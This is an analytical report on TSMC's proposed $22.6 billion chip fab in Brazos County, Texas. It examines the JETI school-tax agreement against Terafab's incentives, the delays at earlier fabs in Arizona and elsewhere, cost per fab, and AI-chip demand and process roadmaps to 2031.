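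Since the state bears most of the cost, a school board has little financial reason to refuse. Under Chapter 313, a district could sign with a company once the comptroller had approved the application. JETI also requires the consent of the governor, who is responsible for the state budget but gets political credit for a new factory. The new law bans the side payments that companies used to make to districts that approved their applications, which had given districts even more reason to say yes.

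### What the county, the city and the state could add

JETI doesn't reduce county tax. Brazos County could offer its own discount but has not published any terms. Grimes County's tax rate is about 65% of Anderson-Shiro's school operating rate. If the same proportion held in Brazos County, TSMC would owe the county roughly $490 million over 20 years. A full exemption would then be worth more to TSMC than the school agreement. It would also cost local people more, because the state doesn't replace a county's lost tax the way it does for a school district.

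The city of College Station can offer little in property tax breaks because the site lies outside its limits, where a Texas city cannot tax property. That would change if the city annexed the land. Even without annexation, the city could help in other ways, such as with water lines or roads.

The state can also give cash. The legislature has put more than $1.5 billion into chip incentives since 2023, according to *Texas’ microchip industry investment luring high-profile firms* (Cobler, 2026). One award gave Texas Instruments $33.6 million to expand its fab in Richardson, near Dallas, according to *Texas awards TSIF grant to Texas Instruments fab expansion* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). A grant of that size would add less than a tenth to TSMC's saving. No request by TSMC for a state grant has become public. The federal tax credit for chip plants covers only property whose construction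 begins by the end of 2026, so a plant started in 2027 would not qualify in either state unless Congress extends the deadline.

### Would TSMC build in Texas without the agreement?

To recommend the application, the comptroller had to find that TSMC would not invest in Texas without the agreement. In the Terafab letter, the office supported a similar finding by citing the company's statement that without the limit its internal rate of return would fall below its minimum, and that it would probably leave Texas for a state such as Arizona. The office also cited confidential documents and passages from two news articles. The passages describe local tax negotiations, Terafab's talks with equipment makers and Musk's wish to make his own chips, but neither compares Texas with another state.

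Terafab also calls the Texas site "the primary location for full-scale deployment" in its application, which is hard to reconcile with a close contest between states. The Texas Comptroller used the same evidence to recommend the fourth phase, which would not start construction until 2035. The public evidence consists mainly of the applicant's own statements. The confidential documents may be much stronger, but nobody outside the process can check them.

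Outsiders can at least check what companies publish. *Comments of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis* (2025), from a research group that often criticizes fossil fuel projects, pointed out that the project description in an ExxonMobil application in Calhoun County did not seem to match the statement of the project's economic benefits. A mismatch like that is a reason to read the benefit estimates skeptically, though it doesn't prove that ExxonMobil would have built there anyway.

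The State Auditor's review does not settle the question either, because the auditors were testing compliance with the law. They interviewed officials and read the files, but did not try to determine where the companies would have gone without a discount.

Economists have tried to answer that question for incentives in general. Timothy Bartik of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center in Michigan, reviewed 30 American studies in 2018. Some surveyed managers, and others compared firms or places with and without incentives. He concluded that typical incentives determine the location of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them. Nathan Jensen, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, studied Chapter 313 itself and estimated that roughly 85 to 90% of its projects would have come to Texas without it.

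Texas gains operating tax from the agreement only if the chance of losing the plant without it is above 47%, far more than Bartik's or Jensen's figures suggest. This assumes that TSMC is certain to build in Texas if it gets the agreement, in which case the state's schools collect $405.2 million in operating tax. Without the agreement, they collect $759.3 million if TSMC comes and nothing if it doesn't. The expected amounts are equal when TSMC has a 53% chance of coming anyway.

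Counting other taxes makes the agreement look better. With school debt tax and county tax included at the Terafab rates, TSMC's full bill would be about $1.57 billion. The agreement would remove about 23% of that, so Texas would come out ahead if the chance of losing the plant without the agreement were above 23%, which is near the top of Bartik's range. This estimate leaves out sales tax and the value of the jobs, as well as the cost of roads, schools and services for the people who move in. It also assumes that the county offers no incentives of its own.

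Defenders of the program would say that past averages are a poor guide to a chip plant. TTARA (2018), a Texas taxpayers' association that speaks largely for business, argued that property tax is the largest tax businesses pay in Texas, and that schools often account for the biggest share of it. This heavy reliance on property tax makes Texas especially expensive for a factory with $14 billion of equipment. Arizona, by contrast, can assess property in an active foreign trade zone at 5% of its value, far below the usual commercial rate.

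Critics of Chapter 313 can't simply apply its failure rate to JETI, which excludes wind and solar and has stricter terms. Chapter 313 covered many wind and solar farms. A wind farm that sells power to Texas has to be near the Texas grid, so a high share of those projects would have come anyway. TTARA says Chapter 313 capped a project's taxable value at $10 million to $100 million for ten years. With a $100 million cap in 2032–41, TSMC would save about $475 million, compared with $354.1 million under JETI.

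These are good replies. TSMC is much more mobile than a wind farm, and it is probably more likely to go elsewhere than the average company Bartik studied. But the after-tax saving is worth less than 1% of the investment in 2027 terms, so it would change TSMC's decision only if Texas and another site were almost equally attractive. TSMC's managers may be using the application to find out whether the choice is that close. The agreement probably makes Texas a little more attractive, but larger considerations will determine where TSMC builds.

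JETI also can't explain why TSMC would choose Brazos County over Sherman or anywhere else in Texas. Every school district can offer the same 50% limit and no more, though a site in an opportunity zone would get a larger discount. The county's terms are more likely to determine which Texas site TSMC chooses.

### What Terafab got next door

Grimes County shows how much tax local governments near College Station will give up to attract a project. On June 3, 2026, its commissioners created a reinvestment zone of more than a thousand acres for Terafab and approved a tax abatement, according to The Real Deal's *Aggieland gives thumbs up to Terafab tax break* (2026). *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures 100% property tax exemption* (Uko, 2026) reports that the deal exempts the project from all county property tax for 35 years.

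On July 14 the Anderson-Shiro and Iola school districts approved JETI discounts that Leinfelder puts at $1.66 billion. The Texas Comptroller quotes Terafab as saying it filed eight applications, four in each district. The $1.66 billion appears to cover all eight, since it is about five times the state's estimated saving for one district's share of the second phase. Strategic Partnerships' *Grimes County industrial development* gives a projected cost of $119 billion for all four phases. The initial buildout could cost $55 billion, and Terafab says it will decide on each later phase after finishing the one before. The school boards must also vote again on the final agreements.

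| | TSMC, Brazos County | Terafab, Grimes County |
|---|---|---|
| Planned investment | $22.6 billion | $119 billion for all four phases |
| School agreements | One, proposed | Eight, in two districts |
| Estimated school tax saving | $354.1 million | $1.66 billion |
| Saving as share of investment | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Planned jobs | 2,099 | More than 3,000 |
| School tax saving per job | About $169,000 | Up to about $550,000 |
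| County tax | No terms published | Full exemption for 35 years |

The two companies would get almost the same school tax discount per dollar invested, as expected under a law with fixed percentages. Terafab's saving per job is much larger because it plans to invest far more per worker, assuming the 3,000 jobs are for the whole campus.

The closest match to TSMC is the part of Terafab's second phase in the Anderson-Shiro district. Its incentive period is also 2032–41, and the state estimates that an agreement would cut its operating tax from $771.4 million to $435.5 million, a saving of $335.8 million. The part of the fourth phase in the same district would save $214.9 million in its 2037–46 incentive period. Terafab could easily cancel a phase so far off, so the later parts of the $1.66 billion are much less certain than TSMC's $354.1 million.

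The county exemption makes the bigger difference. For the same part of the second phase, the state assumes a 90% county discount for nine years, which saves Terafab $261.0 million. A full exemption would save all $501.6 million of county tax over the 20 years in the state's table, and the deal would continue for years after that. The state may have used the smaller discount because the usual Texas law on county abatements limits them to ten years.

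TSMC's managers will know these terms when they negotiate with Brazos County. If the county matched them, the combined school and county discount could exceed $800 million, or nearly 4% of the planned investment. That would be a much stronger reason to choose Texas than the school agreement alone.

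## The record of earlier fabs: how far plans and dates have held

TSMC opened its first advanced fab in the United States in 2024, the year it had originally announced. Its second is about a year behind the original plan. Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, is nearly three years late, and Intel's in Ohio is at least five years late. If TSMC builds as fast as it has in Arizona, it could open a Brazos County fab in 2031, but a late start would probably push the opening into 2032.

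### Phoenix since 2020

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020. It planned to spend $12 billion on a plant that would handle 20,000 wafers a month on a 5-nanometer process, with production starting in 2024. Construction began in April 2021, according to Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*.

A labor shortage during the pandemic soon slowed the work. A report in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* predicted that equipment would arrive several months late and that production would slip from early 2024 to the second half of that year. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) still planned to start production in 2024, now with N4, an improved version of the 5-nanometer process. Seven months later it moved the date to 2025. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) attributes the delay to a shortage of people skilled enough to install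 TSMC's advanced equipment and to workers' struggles with safety and management problems. The company reached an agreement with the construction unions late in 2023.

The fab began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. That was later than TSMC had hoped during construction, but within the year it had promised in 2020 and ahead of its revised date.

The second fab has had a less regular history. In December 2022 TSMC planned to start making 3-nanometer chips there in 2026. In January 2024 it delayed the start to 2027 or 2028. Mark Liu, then the chairman, said that TSMC had not yet chosen the process for the building and that the choice would depend partly on how much the U.S. government paid in incentives. Construction continued, and crews placed the last steel beam in February 2024, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves 'topping' milestone on second fab* (2024). TrendForce's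 *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion* (2025) reports that Wei described the building as complete in April 2025.

TSMC then left it without production equipment for about a year and a half. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company planned to start moving machines in during the fourth quarter of 2026. Focus Taiwan reports that in January 2026 TSMC brought the production date forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged it to speed up.

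TSMC is allowing about a year from the first machines to volume production in its second Arizona fab. The first fab took nearly two years, counting from the ceremony for its first machine in December 2022. The Texas schedule depends on the faster pace, which TSMC has planned in Arizona but not yet achieved.

TSMC broke ground on the third fab in April 2025, and Chen puts the arrival of equipment in September 2027, 29 months later. If installation and testing again took a year, the fab could open in late 2028. TSMC has promised production only "by the end of the decade", so it seems to have allowed for delays. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* puts completion between 2028 and 2030.

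Work on the fourth fab started later than planned. TrendForce reports that in April 2025 Wei expected construction to begin that year. But in January 2026 he said in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was still applying for permits. By April 2026 it had started early construction on the fourth fab and the first packaging plant, a spokesperson confirmed in *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*.

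| Arizona fab | Process | Construction began | First equipment | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | April 2021 | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second | N3 | By December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2026 (plan) | Second half of 2027 (target) |
| Third | N2 and A16 | April 2025 | September 2027 (plan) | By the end of the decade (target) |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | Early work by April 2026 | No date found | No date found |
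| Fifth | More advanced | December 2026 | No date found | No date announced |
| Sixth | More advanced | Not begun | No date found | No date found |

The processes for the fourth, fifth and sixth fabs come from TrendForce's account of Wei's plans in July 2025. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) confirms that TSMC gave no production date for the fifth fab at the groundbreaking. News reports sometimes mix up the fabs. For example, Focus Taiwan wrote in January that TSMC would install equipment in the third fab later in 2026, but in the call transcript Wei mentions 2026 installation only for the second.

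### What later fabs gained from the first

The first fab's yields are now comparable to those in Taiwan, and TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the plant in 2026, GeekRadar reports, although a single device can contain several of them.

In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC had gained a lot of experience in Arizona and had "much more confidence than last year". Some of that experience would help in Texas, because TSMC could send engineers who have already brought an American fab into production. But the Texas plant would need new permits, new utility connections and probably many new contractors. Building a first fab in Brazos County should therefore go more smoothly than building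 the first one in Phoenix did, but less smoothly than adding a seventh there.

TSMC has also brought each process to Arizona well after Taiwan. It started making 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan in late 2022, and the second Arizona fab will start making them almost five years later. N2 entered volume production in Taiwan in late 2025, and the third Arizona fab could follow three to five years later. Wei told investors in April that TSMC gives its newest process priority when allocating land in Taiwan, because production has to work closely with research and development.

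With a similar lag, a fab that opened in Texas in 2031 would use a process that TSMC introduced in Taiwan between 2026 and 2028, which points to A16 or A14. Either would be more advanced than "2-nanometer" suggests, but probably not TSMC's most advanced, because the company plans to have two successors to A14, called A13 and A12, in volume production in 2029.

### Samsung, Intel and TSMC's fabs in Asia

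Samsung announced its Taylor fab in November 2021 and planned to start production in the second half of 2024. The building was well advanced by then, but Samsung had too few customers for the chips. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from Taylor, which gave Samsung a reason to equip the plant. Samsung now plans full volume production in 2027, on a 2-nanometer process instead of the older process it first chose.

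In January 2022, Intel announced plans to build two fabs near Columbus, Ohio, for $20 billion and start production in 2025. By February 2025 Intel had moved the first fab's opening to 2030 or 2031 and the second's to 2032. The company had lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and wanted to match its spending to demand. In July 2025 it said it would slow construction further.

TSMC's fabs in Asia have stayed closer to their plans, though not always. The first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, opened on time in late 2024 and makes older kinds of chips. TSMC first planned to start the second by the end of 2027, but has since switched it to 3-nanometer chips and now plans to start production in 2028. In 2021, TSMC announced a fab in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, to make 28- and 7-nanometer chips from 2024. It later changed the plan to N2, and production began in the fourth quarter of 2025.

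Texas Instruments announced a fab in Sherman, Texas, in November 2021. It planned to start production in 2025 and did so that December. The fab makes analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and voltage, on much older processes.

| Fab | Announced | Planned start | Actual or current start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | May 2020 | 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | None |
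| TSMC Arizona, second | December 2022 | 2026 | Second half of 2027 (target) | About 1 year |
| TSMC Arizona, third | April 2024 | By the end of the decade | Unchanged | None so far |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first | November 2021 | Late 2024 | Late 2024 | None |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second | February 2024 | End of 2027 | 2028 (target) | Up to 1 year |
| TSMC Kaohsiung | November 2021 | 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | About 1 year |
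| Samsung Taylor | November 2021 | Second half of 2024 | 2027 (target) | Nearly 3 years |
| Intel Ohio, first | January 2022 | 2025 | 2030–31 (February 2025 schedule) | 5 to 6 years |
| Texas Instruments Sherman | November 2021 | 2025 | December 2025 | None |

An average of these gaps would mean little because there are only nine fabs, five of the dates are still forecasts, and two of the on-time fabs make older chips, which are easier to bring into production. The companies also announced five of the nine fabs between November 2021 and January 2022, during a chip shortage, when governments were preparing large subsidies.

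Problems on the building site delayed TSMC's Arizona project by months. Samsung and Intel fell several years behind mainly because they lacked customers or money, and neither had any reason to rush to finish a fab it couldn't fill.

TSMC is in a much stronger financial position than either. It held $110 billion in cash and marketable securities in mid-2026 and planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion that year, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The Texas plant would cost about $4.5 billion a year on average over five years, roughly 7% of the 2026 budget. Overseas fabs are forecast to reduce TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 4 percentage points. That margin was 67.7% in the second quarter, so TSMC can afford higher American costs. A fall in demand is a more plausible reason for a long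 delay in Texas than a shortage of cash.

### Testing the 2031 date

The first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. The second will have taken nearly five, including the time the building stood idle, and the Taylor fab about five. If construction of the proposed plant started in mid-2027, the same timelines would put volume production between late 2030 and mid-2032.

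Wei told investors in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, which gives nearly the same range. The pace of the third Arizona fab also fits. At that pace, a Texas fab begun in mid-2027 would receive its first equipment in late 2029, in time for most of the machines to follow in 2030.

TSMC can work much faster in Taiwan. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October that the company planned a new fab there, with production due in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. But Tainan already has TSMC fabs, suppliers and trained crews, so Brazos County could not expect the same speed.

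The construction start date is the less reliable part of the Texas schedule. TSMC started work on its first Arizona fab about 11 months after announcing it, and early construction of the fourth fab began about 13 months after the pledge that included it. TSMC has not yet decided on Texas, and even if it commits early in 2027, construction might not start until around the end of that year. Production would then begin between mid-2031 and the end of 2032, and on this evidence 2032 is at least as likely as 2031.

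### What became of earlier Texas applications

In 2022 Samsung applied for tax limits on 11 more Texas fabs. Community Impact reported that nine would be in Taylor, costing $167.6 billion, and two at Samsung's existing site in Austin, costing $24.5 billion. Together they would employ about 10,000 people. Samsung had not committed to any of them, but Bill Gravell, the chief elected official of Taylor's county, predicted that they would go ahead if Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip plants.

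Congress passed it within days. By the end of 2025 Samsung had announced no groundbreaking for any of the 11.

That looks worse than it is, because Samsung was planning decades ahead. The two Austin fabs would open by 2034 and 2042, so construction of even the earlier one need not have begun yet. Samsung applied when it did because Chapter 313, the older tax program, was about to expire at the end of 2022, and applying preserved its chance of a discount on fabs it might want later.

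TSMC has less reason to apply for a fab it doesn't expect to need soon, because JETI runs until the end of 2033. It has applied for one fab with a 2027 start, not for the dozen or more that might fit on its land. But the size of its site, 3,232 acres in Brazos County, is weak evidence that it will build several. Samsung proposed ten fabs in all for Taylor, where its original site covered roughly 1,200 acres, and has built one.

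Brazos County was also the proposed site of an earlier chip plant. In 2024 America's Foundry Bryan, a subsidiary of the San Francisco startup Substrate, applied for tax breaks on a plant in Bryan, the city next to College Station. According to CoStar's *California Firm Seeks Tax Breaks to Build Semiconductor Plant in Texas*, the plant would occupy 288 acres of a Texas A&M campus and create 2,000 jobs over a decade. Construction could begin in late 2024, and production would start with the plant's opening in 2030. The company was also considering sites in New York and Oregon.

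Substrate's plan resembled TSMC's in its job numbers and opening date, but Substrate had never built a fab. When it publicly presented its method of printing chips with X-rays in October 2025, it had raised about $100 million, less than the price of one of the extreme ultraviolet scanners TSMC uses. No groundbreaking in Bryan has become public, about two years after the earliest date in the application.

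The application suggests what TSMC might ask of the county. In its filing with the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, America's Foundry Bryan listed county tax abatements of 80% for 2026–30 and 50% for 2031–35 among the incentives it had applied for or expected to seek. Those abatements would be generous, but much less so than the full 35-year exemption Terafab received in Grimes County.

Of 13 proposed fabs (Samsung's first Taylor fab, its 11 later proposals and the Bryan plant), one, or 8%, is known to have led to construction. But only the first Taylor fab and the Bryan plant clearly had planned construction dates that have passed. The Taylor fab, which had an established chipmaker behind it, went ahead. TSMC's proposal has far more in common with that fab than with the Bryan plant, so a count of applications is a poor guide to whether it will be built.

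### How many fabs $22.6 billion would buy

TSMC's Arizona pledge has grown at every revision. It rose from $12 billion to $40 billion in December 2022, when TSMC added a second fab, and to $65 billion in April 2024, when it added a third. In March 2025 TSMC added $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center (Deng, 2026, *TSMC pledges extra US$100b for Arizona fab expansion*). It pledged another $100 billion in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion. TSMC told Reuters that the figure had not changed after the December 4 ceremony, according to GeekRadar.

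This growth does not show how reliable TSMC's cost estimates are, because each increase also covered more buildings. The rise from $12 billion to $40 billion could mean that the second fab cost $28 billion, or that the first had become much more expensive. TSMC has not published the cost of each fab.

The number of wafer fabs covered by the July investment is also unclear. Wei told analysts there would probably be "four or more" and agreed that this included both wafer fabs and packaging plants. The Department of Commerce also includes packaging in its total of 12 facilities. But the City of Phoenix and the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) both describe all four additions as fabs making 2-nanometer or more advanced chips. Wei's answer is the better guide because TSMC's own announcement included packaging.

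| Plan | Sum | What it covers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, total in 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs | $20 billion |
| TSMC Arizona, total in 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs | $21.7 billion |
| TSMC Arizona, added in July 2026 | $100 billion | At least four fabs and packaging plants | Up to $25 billion |
| TSMC, Brazos County | $22.6 billion | One fab, with a mask shop | $22.6 billion |
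| Sherman documents, company unidentified | $45 billion | Two fabs | $22.5 billion |
| Samsung Taylor, 2022 filings | $167.6 billion | Nine fabs | $18.6 billion |
| Samsung Austin, 2022 filings | $24.5 billion | Two fabs | $12.3 billion |

Judging by these averages, $22.6 billion would pay for at most one advanced fab, and possibly only part of one. A packaging plant usually costs much less than a wafer fab, so the wafer fabs in the July plan probably cost more than the average. For example, if one of four facilities were a $5 billion packaging plant, the other three would average nearly $32 billion.

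TSMC's earlier plan for Arizona allows a rough estimate of the Texas plant's size. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans* reported that the first two Arizona fabs would together handle around 50,000 wafers a month for $40 billion, or $800 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. At that price, $22.6 billion would pay for about 28,000 wafers a month. But TSMC says N2 capacity costs "substantially" more than N3, and A14 costs more still. If capacity in Texas cost 25% to 50% more than in the Arizona plan, the plant would handle about 19,000 to 23,000 wafers a month, close to the original plan for the first Phoenix fab.

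The cost comparison also casts doubt on the September report of a second American hub. Six fabs at the Brazos County price would cost about $136 billion, roughly half the $265 billion or more that the Economic Daily News reported. The larger sum would make sense if it included packaging plants and later generations of equipment. Otherwise, the newspaper's sources got either the number of fabs or the cost wrong.

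TSMC also has plenty left to build in Arizona, where half of the 12 planned facilities have not broken ground. Even the earlier $165 billion program scheduled construction past 2030. When asked in July for a schedule for the newest $100 billion, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm dates, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers. TSMC could therefore have a new American fab in 2031 without the Texas site, by bringing forward one of the Arizona fabs that has no date yet, as it did with the second fab when customers asked for chips sooner.

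## Market figures: AI chip demand and what a 2031 plant could add

TSMC can't make enough advanced chips to meet demand in 2026, and its managers expect the shortage to last for years. A Texas plant would not ease it before 2031, so today's shortage matters to the proposal mainly as evidence of what customers might want then.

### The October results

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.72 billion, 41.2% more than a year earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Revenue grew 50.9% in Taiwan dollars, but part of that came from the exchange rate. The U.S. dollar figure is the better guide to demand because TSMC sells almost everything in U.S. dollars.

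TSMC forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion. The midpoint would be 58% higher than a year earlier. The company now expects 2026 revenue to grow by about 44%, according to the transcript of the October 15 earnings call in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). That would bring the year's total to roughly $176 billion.

High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue and smartphones 21%. The computing category includes ordinary server processors and networking chips as well as AI processors. TSMC expects revenue from AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing in AI data centers, to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, and Wei said in October that the real rate would probably be higher, according to BusinessNext's *台積電獲利創新高，股價卻遇逆風？* (2026). Growth at the forecast rate would multiply revenue nine- or tenfold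 in five years, but the forecast ends two years before the Texas plant would open.

N2, the process at the lower end of the range covered by the Texas application, supplied 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, up from 3% in the second. Total revenue also grew, so N2 sales roughly tripled in three months. Five fabs in Taiwan now make N2 chips, and TSMC expects the yearly capacity of the N2 family to more than double in 2027. BusinessNext lists Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek as buyers for phone chips, AMD for a server processor, and Microsoft for the main part of its Maia 300 AI chip.

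"The demand, actually, is still far above our capability today to supply," Wei said on the October call, according to ABC News. In July he had told analysts that the gap was much larger than outsiders thought, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). As chief executive, Wei has an interest in describing TSMC's chips as scarce, because scarcity supports both their price and the share price. Still, third-quarter revenue exceeded the top of TSMC's own forecast, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports shortages, citing supply-chain sources.

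The length of the shortage is less certain. In *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, its account of the April call, techsoda expected supply to stay tight for three years, until about spring 2029. Wei has said that TSMC is planning prudently for 2027 because expensive components and a weak economy are hurting consumer products. Memory has become so expensive that phone makers are raising prices. The Texas plant would make chips for phones, among other products, so the AI boom is to some extent reducing demand in another of the plant's markets.

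### What TSMC is spending

TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is a record $60 billion to $64 billion. The company spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. It would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third, to reach even the lower end of its budget. A small shortfall would probably mean that some machines arrived late, so it would be poor evidence of weakening demand.

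The company has declined to give a figure for any later year, saying only that spending in 2026–28 will be significantly higher than the roughly $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. For 2027, 张 reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, compared with an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. Most of the spending on Texas equipment would fall in 2030, three years after the year these forecasts cover.

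TSMC is growing fast enough to afford these sums. The 2026 budget equals about 35% of expected revenue, compared with the little over half of revenue that TSMC spent on new capacity in 2021, during the last chip shortage. The company's cash and marketable securities rose to about $126 billion by the end of September, more than five times the Texas plant's proposed $22.6 billion cost.

TSMC is now building nearly 20 factories at once, while 张 puts its usual pace at four or five. Wei told analysts that TSMC planned to build 13 plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next several years. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) cites a spokesperson who said the $100 billion Wei mentioned at the December 4 ceremony in Phoenix was the sum he had announced in July, so the ceremony did not enlarge that program.

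Equipment supply could limit this expansion more than funding. In July TSMC said it did "not foresee any bottlenecks" in its plans. By October its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, described equipment supply as tight, though he said TSMC had prepared early with its suppliers. ASML cannot build extreme ultraviolet scanners fast enough to meet demand, and memory makers want them too. TSMC is ASML's largest customer and would not need most of the Texas equipment until 2030, so it has time to reserve scanners. But if deliveries fell short, it would have to choose between Texas and its other sites.

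### Wafers, packaging or memory

An AI processor needs three scarce components: logic chips from an advanced wafer, high-bandwidth memory and a package that joins them. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips with thousands of connections that let the processor read data quickly. If any of the three components runs short, unused stocks of the other two build up.

At least two inputs to AI chips, advanced wafers and advanced packaging, are now in short supply. Chen reported in September that TSMC was short of 3-nanometer wafers, 2-nanometer wafers and CoWoS packaging. Nvidia and Apple were taking most of the supply, and Amazon's chip unit had obtained more 3-nanometer capacity. The extra $100 billion that Wei announced for Arizona in July is for advanced packaging plants as well as wafer fabs, so TSMC evidently expects to need more of both.

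Packaging is likely to catch up sooner. Packaging machines take seven to nine months or more to arrive, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, while a new fab takes two or three years just to build. The same article cites market talk that TSMC's CoWoS output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. TSMC assembles packages on these wafers, which are separate from the ones that carry the logic chips.

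DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud AI accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or about 22.3 million. The largest packages TSMC now makes in volume have five times the area a scanner can print at once (26 by 33 millimeters). About 12 squares of that larger area fit on a round wafer. By a rough calculation, 200,000 wafers a month would give TSMC room for nearly 29 million such packages a year.

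If the market talk is right, TSMC's packaging capacity could exceed demand in 2027. But the margin could easily disappear, because some packages fail, other products also use CoWoS, and TSMC may not reach 200,000 wafers until late in the year. Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC is developing versions nine and fourteen times the printable area, and only a few of the largest would fit on a wafer. It plans to move some of this work to square panels, which waste less space at the edges.

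The memory chips used with AI processors come from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, not TSMC. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold essentially all of its 2026 output, and memory prices have risen steeply since. Memory is scarce, but how many finished logic chips are held up by the shortage is unclear. Data centers also need electricity, networking equipment and buildings before they can use more processors.

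A front-end fab in Texas would relieve only the shortage of logic wafers. That shortage takes longer to fix than the other bottleneck within TSMC's control, which is a fair argument for starting early. The fab would be much less valuable if memory or electricity turned out to be the limit in 2031.

### Where TSMC would package the Texas wafers

TSMC has announced no packaging plant in Texas, and Phoenix is the obvious place to send the Texas wafers for packaging. Deutscher, citing CNBC, reports that at least two of the plants there will make packaging components, and TSMC aims to start CoWoS packaging in Arizona before 2029, two years ahead of the Texas opening.

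The plant's distance from Phoenix and Taiwan would hardly matter. Factories ship wafers in sealed boxes of 25, and press reports put the price of an N2 wafer at around $30,000, so one box could hold about $750,000 worth of wafers. TSMC could fly the box to either place for a tiny fraction of that. It already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Phoenix and sends them across the Pacific for packaging.

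More of the packaging supply chain is moving to the United States. TSMC has signed a contract worth about $2 billion with the American foundry GlobalFoundries for the silicon interposers in CoWoS packages, which need only an old process of around 65 nanometers. Amkor, a packaging company, is building a plant near Phoenix and could take some of the work. It is unclear whether these plants will have capacity for Texas wafers after serving the Phoenix fabs.

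### The process roadmap to 2031

TSMC will have moved well beyond its first 2-nanometer process by 2031. The dates below are for the start of volume production in Taiwan.

| Process | Volume production | What changes | Age at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First TSMC process with stacked-sheet transistors | 6 years |
| A16 | Second half of 2026 (earlier plan) | N2-type transistors, with power wiring on the back of the wafer | About 5 years |
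| A14 | 2028 (plan) | Improved transistors, nearly 20% more of them in the same area than N2 | About 3 years |
| A13 | 2029 (plan) | A slightly shrunken A14 | About 2 years |
| A12 | 2029 (plan) | A14 with power wiring on the back | About 2 years |

Wei did not mention A16 in his prepared remarks in July or October, so its date is less certain than the others. A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front for signal wires. This mostly helps large chips that use a lot of power, such as AI processors.

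TSMC says A14 will run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. The power saving may matter more than the speed to a data center short of electricity. A13 shrinks the A14 design to 97% of its length and width, which cuts its area by about 6%. It keeps A14's design rules, so customers can move to it without starting their designs over.

TSMC's N3, N2 and A14 processes are spaced three years apart. At that pace, TSMC would start the next full generation in Taiwan around 2031, so a Texas plant that opened with A14 would be about one generation behind Taiwan. Phoenix might be level with Texas or ahead of it, since TSMC has listed A14 for the Arizona complex without giving a date. Taiwan's limits on technology sent abroad could also keep the newest process out of both states.

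The Texas plant might still have enough customers if it used an older process. TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a process once capacity reached its target, but it is still building N3 fabs because demand has been so strong. One in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2028, more than five years after N3 debuted. A Texas fab that opened with N2 in 2031 would start at a similar stage in that process's life. Wei expects A14 to be even larger and longer-lasting than N2.

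Timing is also a problem for the mask shop and the scanners. TSMC plans to adopt new High-NA extreme ultraviolet scanners in 2030, according to Wallstreetcn. These gather light from a wider angle and can print finer lines. But with today's 6-inch masks they print only half the usual area at a time, so large chips need extra exposures. TSMC is working with ASML on 12-inch masks to solve this and wants to introduce them in 2031, the year the Texas plant would open.

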